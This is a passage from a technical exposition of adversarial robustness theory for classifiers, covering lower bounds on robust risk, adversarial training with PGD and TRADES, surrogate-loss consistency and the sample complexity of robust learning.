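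No classifier can do better than this value. As in the striped example, partners at most 2r apart have overlapping balls, so each such pair produces at least one robust error. In the best matching, a share 1 − D of the pairs is this close, so the robust error rates of the two classes add up to at least 1 − D. The robust risk is half their sum, so it is at least (1 − D)/2.

Showing that some classifier reaches the value, or comes as close to it as one likes, takes a theorem of Strassen. Let S be any set of inputs. Label-1 inputs in S can find close partners only within distance 2r of S. If P₁(S) is larger than P₀(S^2r), the excess must have distant partners, so D is at least P₁(S) − P₀(S^2r). Strassen's theorem states that the largest such difference, over all sets S, is exactly D. Take an S that attains it, and let the classifier output 1 within distance r of S and 0 elsewhere. The adversary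 cannot change the prediction for any label-1 input in S, and it can fool a label-0 input only if that input is within 2r of S. The robust risk is therefore at most

½·(1 − P₁(S)) + ½·P₀(S^2r) = ½·(1 − D).

On the line with r = 0.05, shifting the label-0 inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 right by 0.1 matches them with the label-1 inputs from 0.5 to 0.6. These are 20% of each class, and no matching pairs a larger share within a distance of 0.1. D is therefore 0.8 and the lowest robust risk is 0.10. The set S from 0.6 to 1 attains this value of D and leads to a threshold at 0.55. The set from 0.5 to 1 also attains it and leads to a threshold at 0.45.

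At r = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula gives the Bayes risk. D falls as r grows. Once it reaches zero, the classes can be matched so that all pairs are close, and the best robust risk is ½, which a constant classifier achieves. Pydi and Jog show that if label 0 is T times as common as label 1, the adversary can choose which part of the larger class to match with the smaller one, and the lowest risk is (1 − D′)/(T + 1), where D′ is the smallest value of D over these choices.

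The robust loss lets the adversary see h before acting, but in n-dimensional space the adversary can do equally well against the best classifier by committing in advance to a certain pair of moved distributions, Q₀ and Q₁. Even the best classifier chosen with full knowledge of this pair has a standard risk of ½·(1 − D), which equals the lowest achievable robust risk. The best robust classifier is therefore also a Bayes optimal classifier for the moved data.

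For a finite set of images, a computer can find D by solving a matching problem. Pydi and Jog did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets and obtained positive lower bounds at some radii. On CIFAR-10, no two differently labelled training images lie within 2r of each other at the usual ℓ∞ radius, so D is 1 and the bound is zero. The distribution the images come from may well have a smaller D.

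### Two normal distributions

Suppose the labels are equally common, and the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean −1 for label 0 or +1 for label 1. With the threshold at 0, a label-0 input causes a robust error if it exceeds −r, which has probability Φ(r − 1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. By symmetry, the probability is the same for label 1, so the robust risk is also Φ(r − 1).

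The threshold at 0 has robust risk Φ(r − 1), and no classifier does better. Shifting the distribution for label 0 to the right by 2r moves its mean to 2r − 1, at distance 2 − 2r from the other mean. The area that lies under both density curves is then 2Φ(r − 1), so this share of each class can be matched with the other class at distance exactly 2r. Hence D is at most 1 − 2Φ(r − 1), and the lowest possible risk is at least Φ(r − 1).

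| r | D | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.197 | 0.401 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 |

An adversary with a budget of 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the means, nearly doubles the unavoidable error. In the worst case, the adversary shifts the two distributions so that their means are −0.5 and +0.5. When r > 1, the threshold at 0 has a higher robust risk than a constant classifier, and at r = 1.5 the threshold's robust risk is 0.69.

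In n dimensions the same result holds for ℓ2 balls if the features are independent and have equal variance within each class. Only the distance between the two means matters, and the best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between them.

### Where the best boundary lies

The threshold at 0 is optimal for every r up to 1, but this depends on the symmetry. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, explain why the best robust classifier is harder to find than the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier's label can be chosen separately at each input, but under robust loss the label of a point z affects every example whose ball contains z.

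Suppose inputs lie on a line and h outputs 0 below a threshold t and 1 above it. Moving t slightly to the right exposes label-1 inputs near t + r to the adversary and protects label-0 inputs near t − r. At the best threshold, these effects usually balance, so the density of label 1 at t + r, weighted by how common the label is, equals the weighted density of label 0 at t − r. This condition replaces the pointwise rule.

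Suppose the two normal distributions are unchanged, but only 20% of the inputs have label 1. The Bayes classifier's threshold is then 0.69. For r = 0.5, the best robust threshold is 1.39 by Dobriban and colleagues' formula.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.69 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| Switches at 1.39 | 0.137 | 0.186 |
| Always 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

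The Bayes classifier is now less robust than one that ignores the input. More of the common class lies near the boundary, so the adversary gains most from that class, and the best robust boundary moves further into the rare class's region. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best robust classifier for this model is linear, and that it is the Bayes classifier for the same model with each mean moved a distance r toward the other.

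Equally common classes can show the same effect if their spreads differ. Pydi and Jog consider two normal distributions with the same mean. If that mean is 0 and the standard deviations are 1 for label 0 and 2 for label 1, the Bayes classifier outputs 0 between −1.36 and 1.36. At r = 0.5, the most robust classifier outputs 0 between −2.35 and 2.35.

With three classes, a slight change in how common each class is can make the best robust classifier jump between predicting all three classes and never predicting one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three normal distributions in a row and look for the best classifier that gives the middle class a slab between two parallel boundaries. A slab narrower than 2r is useless, because the ball around every input in it crosses a boundary. The two boundaries should therefore either be more than 2r apart or coincide, in which case the classifier never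 predicts the middle class.

### Existence and uniqueness

The formula gives the lowest value but does not guarantee that a classifier attains it, since a sequence of increasingly complicated regions might approach the value without reaching it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, credit Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) with proving that an optimal classifier exists for closed balls. Bungert and others proved the same for open balls. Pydi and Jog prove it for any norm on n-dimensional space, but in more general metric spaces they guarantee only classifiers whose risk is arbitrarily close to the optimum.

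Their proof for n-dimensional space uses an inequality that also describes the set of optimal classifiers. For two regions A and C,

P₀((A ∪ C)^r) + P₀((A ∩ C)^r) ≤ P₀(A^r) + P₀(C^r).

This holds because expanding the union gives the union of the expansions, while expanding the intersection gives a subset of the intersection of the expansions. The same inequality applies to P₁ and the complements. The robust risks of A ∪ C and A ∩ C therefore add up to no more than the robust risks of A and C. If A and C are both optimal, so are A ∪ C and A ∩ C.

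More than one classifier can be optimal. In the example on the line, every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 has a robust risk of 0.10 at r = 0.05. Both densities are flat, so moving the threshold within this range exposes as many inputs of one class as it protects of the other.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) gives a second cause. No perturbed input lands on a point farther than r from all the data, so the labels of such points have no effect on the risk. This remains true when the 0-1 loss is replaced with a strictly convex one, such as the cross-entropy loss that networks usually minimise. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) therefore works with classifiers that are unique "up to degeneracy", which ignores points that can be relabelled without changing the robust risk. Its bounds for surrogate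 losses are most useful when this weaker uniqueness holds. The thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55 are not unique even in this weaker sense. Starting from the threshold at 0.55, also giving label 1 to the single point 0.5 raises the robust risk from 0.10 to 0.15.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that for two classes the best robust classifier is unique if both classes have densities and each occupies a connected region. In their model, the adversary incurs a penalty for each move, and a perturbation ball is the special case in which moves up to r carry no penalty and longer ones are impossible. These conditions do not guarantee uniqueness for perturbation balls, because the classes on the line meet them but have more than one best robust classifier. When the best classifier is unique, the one computed from a sample converges to it as the sample grows,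 and the lowest risk on the sample is approximately normally distributed around its mean.

### Small radii

At a fixed radius r, the most robust classifier can be far from the Bayes classifier, as the striped example shows, but it usually approaches the Bayes classifier as r goes to zero. In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) measure the gap by the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' decision regions, which is the greatest distance from a point of either region to the other region. This is stricter than comparing volumes, because a long thin spike of wrong labels has a small volume but a large Hausdorff distance. They prove that the distance goes to zero within any bounded part of the space, provided the Bayes classifier is unique and the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from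 the Bayes classifier's boundary.

The analysis starts from an identity of Bungert and others, which writes robust risk as standard risk plus the boundary error, expressed as r times a kind of perimeter. For small r in the plane, the boundary error is approximately r times the length of the decision boundary, with each stretch weighted by the density of the data there, so an adversary adds more risk when the boundary is long and runs through regions where the data is dense.

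The 2024 proof bounds the distance by a multiple of r^(1/(n+2)), where n is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072, so at r = 0.01 this power is 0.9985 and the bound gives almost no information. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues replaced it with a multiple of √r for boundaries with corners and a multiple of r for smooth ones. These powers of r are the same in every dimension, but the constants still depend on n, and in the smooth case they grow in proportion to it.

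A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the Bayes boundary in the plane has a corner, and a classifier cuts it off at a scale s. This shortens the boundary in proportion to s, which reduces robust risk in proportion to r·s. But the cut also relabels an area proportional to s², where the class densities differ in proportion to s, so it adds standard risk in proportion to s³. The reduction is larger than the increase as long as s is below some multiple of √r. On a smooth, curved boundary, shifting a stretch by s also gives a reduction proportional to r·s, but standard risk rises in proportion to s², so the best shift is a multiple of r. The normal distributions with 20% of inputs in one class follow this second pattern. Their best threshold is 0.693/(1 − r), which differs from the Bayes threshold by 0.007 at r = 0.01 and by 0.077 at r = 0.1.

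Morris and colleagues prove similar bounds for the classifier that is best on a finite sample, but the number of examples has to grow like r^(−Cn), with C between 1.5 and 3. For n = 10 features, r = 0.1 and C = 2, r^(−Cn) is 10²⁰.

If several Bayes classifiers exist, the limit selects among them. For instance, if the labels in some region are fair coin flips, the boundary of a Bayes classifier can run anywhere through it. Bungert and Stinson proved that, under some regularity conditions, the most robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar result for adversarially trained networks. Among the functions with the lowest standard risk, training selects one that minimises the average size of its gradient over the data plus a penalty on the network's complexity.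 The gradient's size is measured in the dual norm, which for an ℓ∞ adversary is the sum of the absolute derivatives. This favours functions that respond to only a few pixels at a time.

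## Trainable losses that stand in for the robust loss

No practical training method minimises robust risk itself. The robust loss is always 0 or 1, so a tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves the number of robust errors on the training set unchanged, and the gradient of that number is zero wherever it exists. Gradient descent, which moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error fastest, therefore cannot reduce it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that minimising the robust loss is NP-hard in general, even at r = 0. Training can therefore only approximate robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the sample.

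Training uses a surrogate loss instead. With labels −1 and +1 and a score f, the surrogate φ(α) is a non-increasing function of the functional margin α = y·f(x). The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−α)), are always at least as large as the 0-1 loss. With more than two classes, the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

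### The min-max objective

As described earlier, Mądry and colleagues choose the network parameters θ that minimise the expected worst-case loss,

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S].

The inner maximization attacks one example, and the outer minimization trains the network. If L is at least 1 on every wrong prediction, the inner maximum is at least the robust loss, so a small objective value guarantees a small robust risk. A large value does not imply a large robust risk, because L can also be large on points that the network labels correctly.

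Adversarial training works on the two problems in turn. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each training step moves every image in a batch to a random point in its ball. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has moved more than 8 from its original value to that limit. It does this seven times. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm then computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and takes one ordinary descent step. The next attack uses the updated network. Each training step needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

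The parameter update relies on Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and a single point z attains the inner maximum, the gradient of that maximum with respect to θ is the gradient of the loss at z, with z held fixed. These conditions do not quite hold in practice, because ReLU units are not smooth and PGD may find a local maximum that is not the highest. Mądry and colleagues argue that the method works anyway, since the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

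### What an imperfect inner maximum costs

When several points tie for the maximum loss, a descent step computed at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 result that contradicts this. Take a single input x = 0 with label +1, a radius of 2, and the linear score f(z) = wz + b with w = b = 0. The hinge loss is 1 everywhere in the ball, so every point is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns z = 2. A descent step of size 0.1 gives w = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which raises the score at 2 to 0.5 but lowers the score at −2 to −0.3, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.3. Averaging the gradients at 2 and −2 would change only b and lower the loss everywhere in the ball. The 2023 work proposes a method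 of this kind, which computes several adversarial examples and looks for the best combination of their gradients.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that training can stall when the attack misses the maximum, because the gradient can be zero at the point the attack returns but nonzero at the true maximum. With the hinge loss, this happens whenever the attack returns a point with a margin above 1 while another point in the ball has a margin below 1.

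A weak attack also breaks the guarantee, because the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks with the same wide architecture, one against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and the other against PGD. The table gives the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Unperturbed | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
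|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network did better on attacked images than on unperturbed ones, but it had no robustness. The one-step attack produces such a narrow set of perturbed images that the network can learn to recognise them.

PGD appears to come much closer to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, although the points where it ended lay far apart. They concede that this doesn't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss.

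With more than two classes, even a perfect search for the point with the highest cross-entropy can return a correctly classified point when a misclassified one exists. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, shown here with ten classes. At a point A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. At a point B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is right at A and wrong at B, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and only 0.71 at B. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks A, and the attack appears to fail even though B is misclassified.

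Robey and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender need different objectives. Their attacker maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, trying each wrong class in turn. If the exact maximum of this difference is positive, the point that attains it is misclassified. The defender then minimises cross-entropy at the point found. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack matched AutoAttack, and the training avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training goes on. They also argue that ordinary adversarial training has no guarantee. This is too strong when the inner maximum is exact, because the largest cross-entropy over the ball, divided by ln 2, is still an upper bound on the robust loss.

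### The bound behind TRADES

Zhang and colleagues start from the split of robust risk into standard risk and boundary error, the probability that a correctly labelled input lies in the margin region, and use a separate surrogate for each part. Let R* be the Bayes risk. For any surrogate φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 that meets a mild condition, and for any λ > 0, they prove that

R_r(h) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate risk) + E[max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all x′ in the ball around x].

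The excess surrogate risk is the average of φ(y·f(x)) on unperturbed inputs, minus its lowest possible value. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if, at every input, predicting the less probable label gives a higher expected surrogate loss than the best score does. A function ψ, which depends on φ, is used to turn the excess surrogate risk into a bound on the excess standard risk. For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, so if the excess hinge risk is 0.02, the excess standard risk is at most 0.02.

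The second term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If x lies in the margin region, some x′ in the ball has a score of the opposite sign or zero, so f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0 and φ is at least 1 at that x′. Like the stability term of Zhai and colleagues, the second term ignores the true label. It therefore also counts misclassified inputs in the margin region, but it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

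TRADES drops ψ⁻¹ and minimises

E[φ(y·f(x)) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all x′ in the ball around x].

The first term stands for standard error and the second for boundary error. For networks with many classes, Zhang and colleagues replace both with cross-entropy. The second term compares the network's output on x′ with its output on x and has weight 1/λ. The training step is like that of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attack is designed to change the network's output instead of raising the loss on the true label. The attack starts from x plus a little random noise, because at x the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

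Raising the weight 1/λ reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as the table shows for a small network on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 under a 20-step attack.

| 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

On a larger network with 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% ordinary accuracy and 56.61% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% ordinary accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack.

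Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound of this form can be smaller for all distributions and classifiers at once. For a particular distribution, however, a classifier that minimises the bound need not minimise robust risk, because the bound measures the distance from the Bayes risk. In the striped example, the Bayes risk is 0 but the lowest robust risk is 1/2, so the right-hand side is at least 1/2 for every classifier.

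### Consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent for robust risk if, for every data distribution, the robust risk of a sequence of score functions approaches its infimum whenever their worst-case surrogate risk does. Both infima are over all measurable functions, so the definition ignores limits on data and network size.

For standard risk, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at α = 0, as the hinge, logistic and exponential losses do. One can choose the best score separately at each input, and with such a loss that score has the sign of the more probable label.

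With an adversary, no convex loss guarantees that a classifier approaching the lowest worst-case loss also approaches the lowest robust risk, as Meunier and others showed in 2022. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, each label is a fair coin flip, and r = 1, so an adversary can move any input to any other. The lowest robust risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. Let f_n be −1/n everywhere except at the single point 0.5, where it is +1/n. The adversary can always move the input to a point where f_n has the wrong sign, so the robust risk of f_n is 1 for every n. Its worst-case hinge risk is 1 + 1/n, which approaches the lowest possible value, 1, as n grows.

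The failure occurs because the average hinge loss is the same for a confident guess and an undecided one when the labels are evenly split. A score of α has an average loss of ½(1 − α) + ½(1 + α) = 1 for every α between −1 and 1. Scores can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, where a tiny change in the score can flip the prediction while barely changing the hinge loss.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this is the only obstacle. For continuous, non-negative and non-increasing losses that tend to zero as α grows, φ is consistent for robust risk if and only if

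inf over α of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0).

In other words, on an evenly split input, some nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't satisfy this, because the average of its values at α and −α is never below its value at 0. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), can. It is 1 for a wrong label, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. At α = ρ, the average is ½·0 + ½·1 = ½, which is less than φ(0) = 1. In the coin-flip example, its worst-case risk is 1 for every f_n but only ½ for the constant score ρ, so the bad sequence does not approach the minimum risk.

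| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) | Consistent for robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

All five losses are consistent for standard risk. The sigmoid loss is not convex, but it is still inconsistent for robust risk because its values at α and −α always add up to 2.

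The proof uses the adversary from the previous section, who commits in advance to a pair of moved distributions. A sequence of score functions that minimises the worst-case surrogate risk must also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data. Under the condition, this forces the scores away from zero on all but a vanishing share of the data. The worst surrogate loss in a ball must also approach the loss at the point the adversary chose. Since almost no scores are near zero, the scores at these two points then have the same sign, so the predictions are as stable as the surrogate loss implies.

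Frank and Niles-Weed also show that, for the ρ-margin loss, the excess robust risk is at most the excess worst-case ρ-margin risk. This holds because the lowest worst-case ρ-margin risk equals the lowest robust risk, and the loss is never below the 0-1 loss. If the lowest robust risk is 0.10 and training reaches a worst-case ρ-margin risk of 0.12, the classifier's robust risk is within 0.02 of the best possible. However, the loss is constant wherever the classifier's label is wrong, so misclassified points contribute no gradient.

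### Distributions on which convex losses work

The coin-flip example is extreme, and a convex loss may still work for the distribution at hand. Frank (2024; journal version 2026) shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss such as the hinge is consistent for that distribution exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, meaning apart from points whose labels do not affect the robust risk.

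For two equally common normal distributions with the same variance, the robust risk has a unique minimizer when r is less than half the distance between the means. With means −1 and +1, this requires r < 1. When r ≥ 1, always answering 0 and always answering 1 both have the lowest possible robust risk, and they disagree everywhere. If the two distributions share a mean but differ in variance, the minimizer is unique at every radius.

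Uniqueness can fail on ordinary data. In the example on the line with r = 0.05, every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 is optimal, so the hinge loss is not consistent there. As a counterexample, with label 0 treated as −1, let the nth score be −1 below 0.45, +1 from 0.55 upwards, and −1/n in between, except at 0.5, where it is +1/n. Its worst-case hinge risk is 0.2 + 0.1/n. No score can have a risk below 0.2, because each label-0 input from 0.4 to 0.5 can be perturbed to the same point as the label-1 input 0.1 to its right, and the two hinge losses at that point add up to at least 2. As n grows, the hinge risk therefore approaches its minimum, while the robust risk stays at 0.15 instead of the optimal 0.10.

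Such a sequence is possible under the hinge loss, but gradient descent may never produce it. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique optimal classifier, especially in more than one dimension. He also gives an example where the Bayes classifier is unique but the robust one is not unique at any positive radius.

In practice, training also searches only a limited class of functions, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reviews work on consistency within a given class. For standard risk over all measurable functions, a loss is consistent exactly when it is calibrated, a condition that one can check at a single input. With an adversary, calibration is still necessary but no longer sufficient, so proving consistency requires further assumptions.

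### Rates and rankings

Consistency describes a limit and does not bound the robust risk at a given surrogate risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* supplied such bounds in June 2025. If the lowest possible robust risk is zero, for instance because the classes are more than 2r apart, robust risk is at most the worst-case surrogate risk divided by φ(0). This holds for convex losses such as the hinge loss, where φ(0) = 1, so a worst-case hinge risk of 0.03 guarantees a robust risk of at most 0.03.

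When some error is unavoidable, the rate depends on how evenly the labels are split after the best attack. Suppose the inputs lie in two blocks at least 2r apart, and label +1 has probability 1/4 in the left block and 3/4 in the right. The adversary then gains nothing by moving inputs, and the excess robust risk is at most 5.24 times the excess hinge risk. This factor grows without limit as the probabilities approach 1/2. For two normal distributions, the bound is more complicated. It weakens as r approaches half the distance between the means and fails when r reaches that value. Nobody knows whether these bounds are the best possible.

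Even a consistent loss can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as robust risk only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a term that depends only on the label. With cross-entropy, hinge, logistic and similar losses, a classifier with robust risk near 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than one with robust risk 0.

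For example, suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.01 on every example. Its robust risk is 0, but its worst-case hinge risk is 0.99. Suppose another has a worst-case margin of −0.01 on 90% of examples and 1 on the rest. Its robust risk is 0.9, but its hinge risk is lower than the first classifier's, at 0.909. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 also favors the second classifier, with risks of 0.99 for the first and 0.9 for the second. This is compatible with the loss's consistency, since neither classifier is near its minimum. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with lower cross-entropy under attack had higher error under attack. They searched for such pairs, so the result does not show how common these pairs are.

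## Learning a classifier with small robust risk from examples

Surrogate losses make training feasible, but a network that does well on its training set may still do badly on new inputs. Robust learning theory studies how many examples guarantee a small robust risk. It ignores the computational problem by assuming that a learner can carry out robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) exactly, which means finding a classifier in a class H with the fewest robust errors on the sample.

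### Robust learnability

A class H is robustly learnable for a perturbation map U if it is agnostically PAC learnable with robust risk in place of standard risk. For every data distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier whose robust risk is at most ε above the lowest in H. The learner knows U and trains on unperturbed examples, and the adversary perturbs inputs only after training.

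Robust realisability requires a member of H with zero robust risk, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary realisability. In the example on the line, one threshold has zero standard risk, but at r = 0.05 none has a robust risk below 0.10, so the robust learning problem is agnostic.

The definition uses the label of the original input, so the impossibility results for exact-in-the-ball risk do not apply to it.

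### Where the usual argument breaks

Ordinary empirical risk minimisation works because a class of VC dimension d can label m points in only a limited number of ways. Sauer's lemma bounds this number by (em/d)^d when m ≥ d ≥ 1. For d = 3 and m = 1,000, the bound is less than a billion, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. Because of this limit, a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of the risk of every classifier in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The classifier with the fewest errors on the sample then has risk close to the lowest in the class.

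The robust loss on an example depends on the labels that h gives to every point of U(x), so counting the label patterns on the m inputs does not bound the number of loss patterns. If each perturbation set has at most k members, the losses depend on at most km labels, and there are at most (ekm/d)^d patterns. The sample then has to grow only by a factor of order log k. This bound does not apply to a perturbation ball in ordinary space, because the ball contains infinitely many points.

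Montasser and colleagues show how badly learning can go. Suppose 300 inputs lie on a line, 10 apart, with r = 1, and every input has the true label 1. For each choice of 100 of the 300 balls, define a classifier that outputs 0 at one point in each chosen ball, never at the centre, and 1 everywhere else. The points can be chosen so that no two classifiers output 0 at the same point, because each ball contains infinitely many points.

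The class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need two classifiers that both output 0 on the first point but differ on the second, and no two members of the class output 0 on the same point. Even so, if the class included such a classifier for every subset of the balls, not only those of size 100, its robust losses on the 300 examples would take all 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

Now let the data distribution be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs. The classifier whose zeros all lie in the other 100 balls has zero robust risk. A proper learner that sees 100 examples must output a member of the class, and every member has 100 vulnerable balls. The learner can place these around inputs it has not seen, but at least half of the 200 or more unseen inputs occur under the distribution, and the sample gives no information about which ones. On average over the choice of the 200 inputs and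 the sample, at least 50 of the vulnerable balls therefore surround inputs that occur, and the robust risk is at least 50/200 = 1/4. So for some choice of the 200 inputs, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

More data would help with this particular class, so Montasser and colleagues combine one such class for every sample size m, each with 3m inputs of its own. A classifier built for one group of inputs outputs 0 on the main inputs of all the others, which makes it useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no finite sample is enough for any proper learner, meaning any rule that outputs a member of the class. The failure therefore does not depend on RERM picking badly among tied classifiers.

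A learner that may output a classifier outside the class can simply always answer 1, which has zero robust risk under each of these hard distributions. A majority vote of any three different classifiers built for the same group also outputs 1 throughout that group's balls, since at most one of the three can output 0 at any point.

### Classes for which one RERM is enough

Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the robust losses take every possible pattern. If it is finite and equal to d_U, RERM comes within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples of order

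(d_U·log(d_U/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

This dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, as in the construction above, or much smaller. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example where it is smaller. Suppose H contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can change any input into any other. Every non-constant classifier then makes a robust error on every example, so only the two constant classifiers matter. If one of them has zero robust risk, a single labeled example is enough to identify it. Robust learning therefore does not require finite VC dimension.

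For half-spaces and norm balls, the adversary makes no difference to the dimension. Write the label as s = ±1 and the score as w·x + b. The half-space classifies the whole ball correctly exactly when

s(w·x + b) − r‖w‖* > 0.

This condition is linear in n + 2 numbers (the n weights, b and ‖w‖*), so conditions of this form can shatter at most n + 2 examples. Cullina and colleagues prove that the maximum is exactly n + 1, the same as without an adversary.

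Ashtiani and colleagues reach a more general condition through the margin class, the collection of margin regions of all classifiers in H. Let D be the VC dimension of H plus that of its margin class. If D is finite, RERM succeeds in the agnostic setting with a number of examples of order

(D log D + log(1/δ))/ε².

An example has robust loss 1 exactly when it lies in the error region or the margin region. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of error patterns and the number of margin patterns on a sample of m examples. These two patterns determine the loss pattern, so the number of loss patterns is at most the product of the two counts. This product is less than 2^m once m exceeds a constant multiple of D log D, so uniform convergence holds again.

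For a linear classifier with a norm ball, the margin region is a strip between two parallel hyperplanes. This strip is the intersection of two half-spaces, so the same kind of counting shows that the margin class has finite VC dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural combinations of classes and perturbations satisfy this condition. In the construction with the isolated zeros, the perturbation sets are ordinary balls on a line, and the problem is that the margin class has infinite VC dimension.

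#### What unlabelled inputs save

If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, a learner can use unlabelled inputs to rule out classifiers whose margin region is large. This saves labels when the margin class has a much larger VC dimension than H. Ashtiani and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, d/ε labelled examples and d_mar/ε unlabelled inputs suffice, where d and d_mar are the VC dimensions of H and the margin class. If d = 10 and d_mar = 1,000, the learner uses about a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs as labels.

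A learner that knew the exact probability of every margin region would succeed even if d_mar is infinite. In the example with 300 inputs, it would discard every classifier whose margin region has positive probability, leaving only the right one. No finite number of unlabelled inputs can replace this knowledge. All labels in that example are 1, so labels add no information, and the proof that proper learners fail with any number of labelled inputs also applies to unlabelled ones.

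Zhai and colleagues report experiments in which adding unlabelled images to adversarial training improved robustness on new MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

### The boosting learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that, for any U, an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their method for the realisable case combines many RERMs into a vote that correctly classifies every perturbation of every training example.

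The learner first runs RERM on every group of about d training examples, which gives a long but finite list of classifiers. The training examples may have infinitely many perturbed versions, but the learner needs only one representative of all those that share a correct label and get the same prediction from every classifier on the list. It then runs boosting on the representatives, building a vote in rounds and putting more weight on the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. Whatever the weights, some classifier on the list has a weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every representative, and therefore at every perturbed training point.

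The guarantee for new data comes from compression. If k of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct the final classifier, and it makes no robust errors on the sample, its robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

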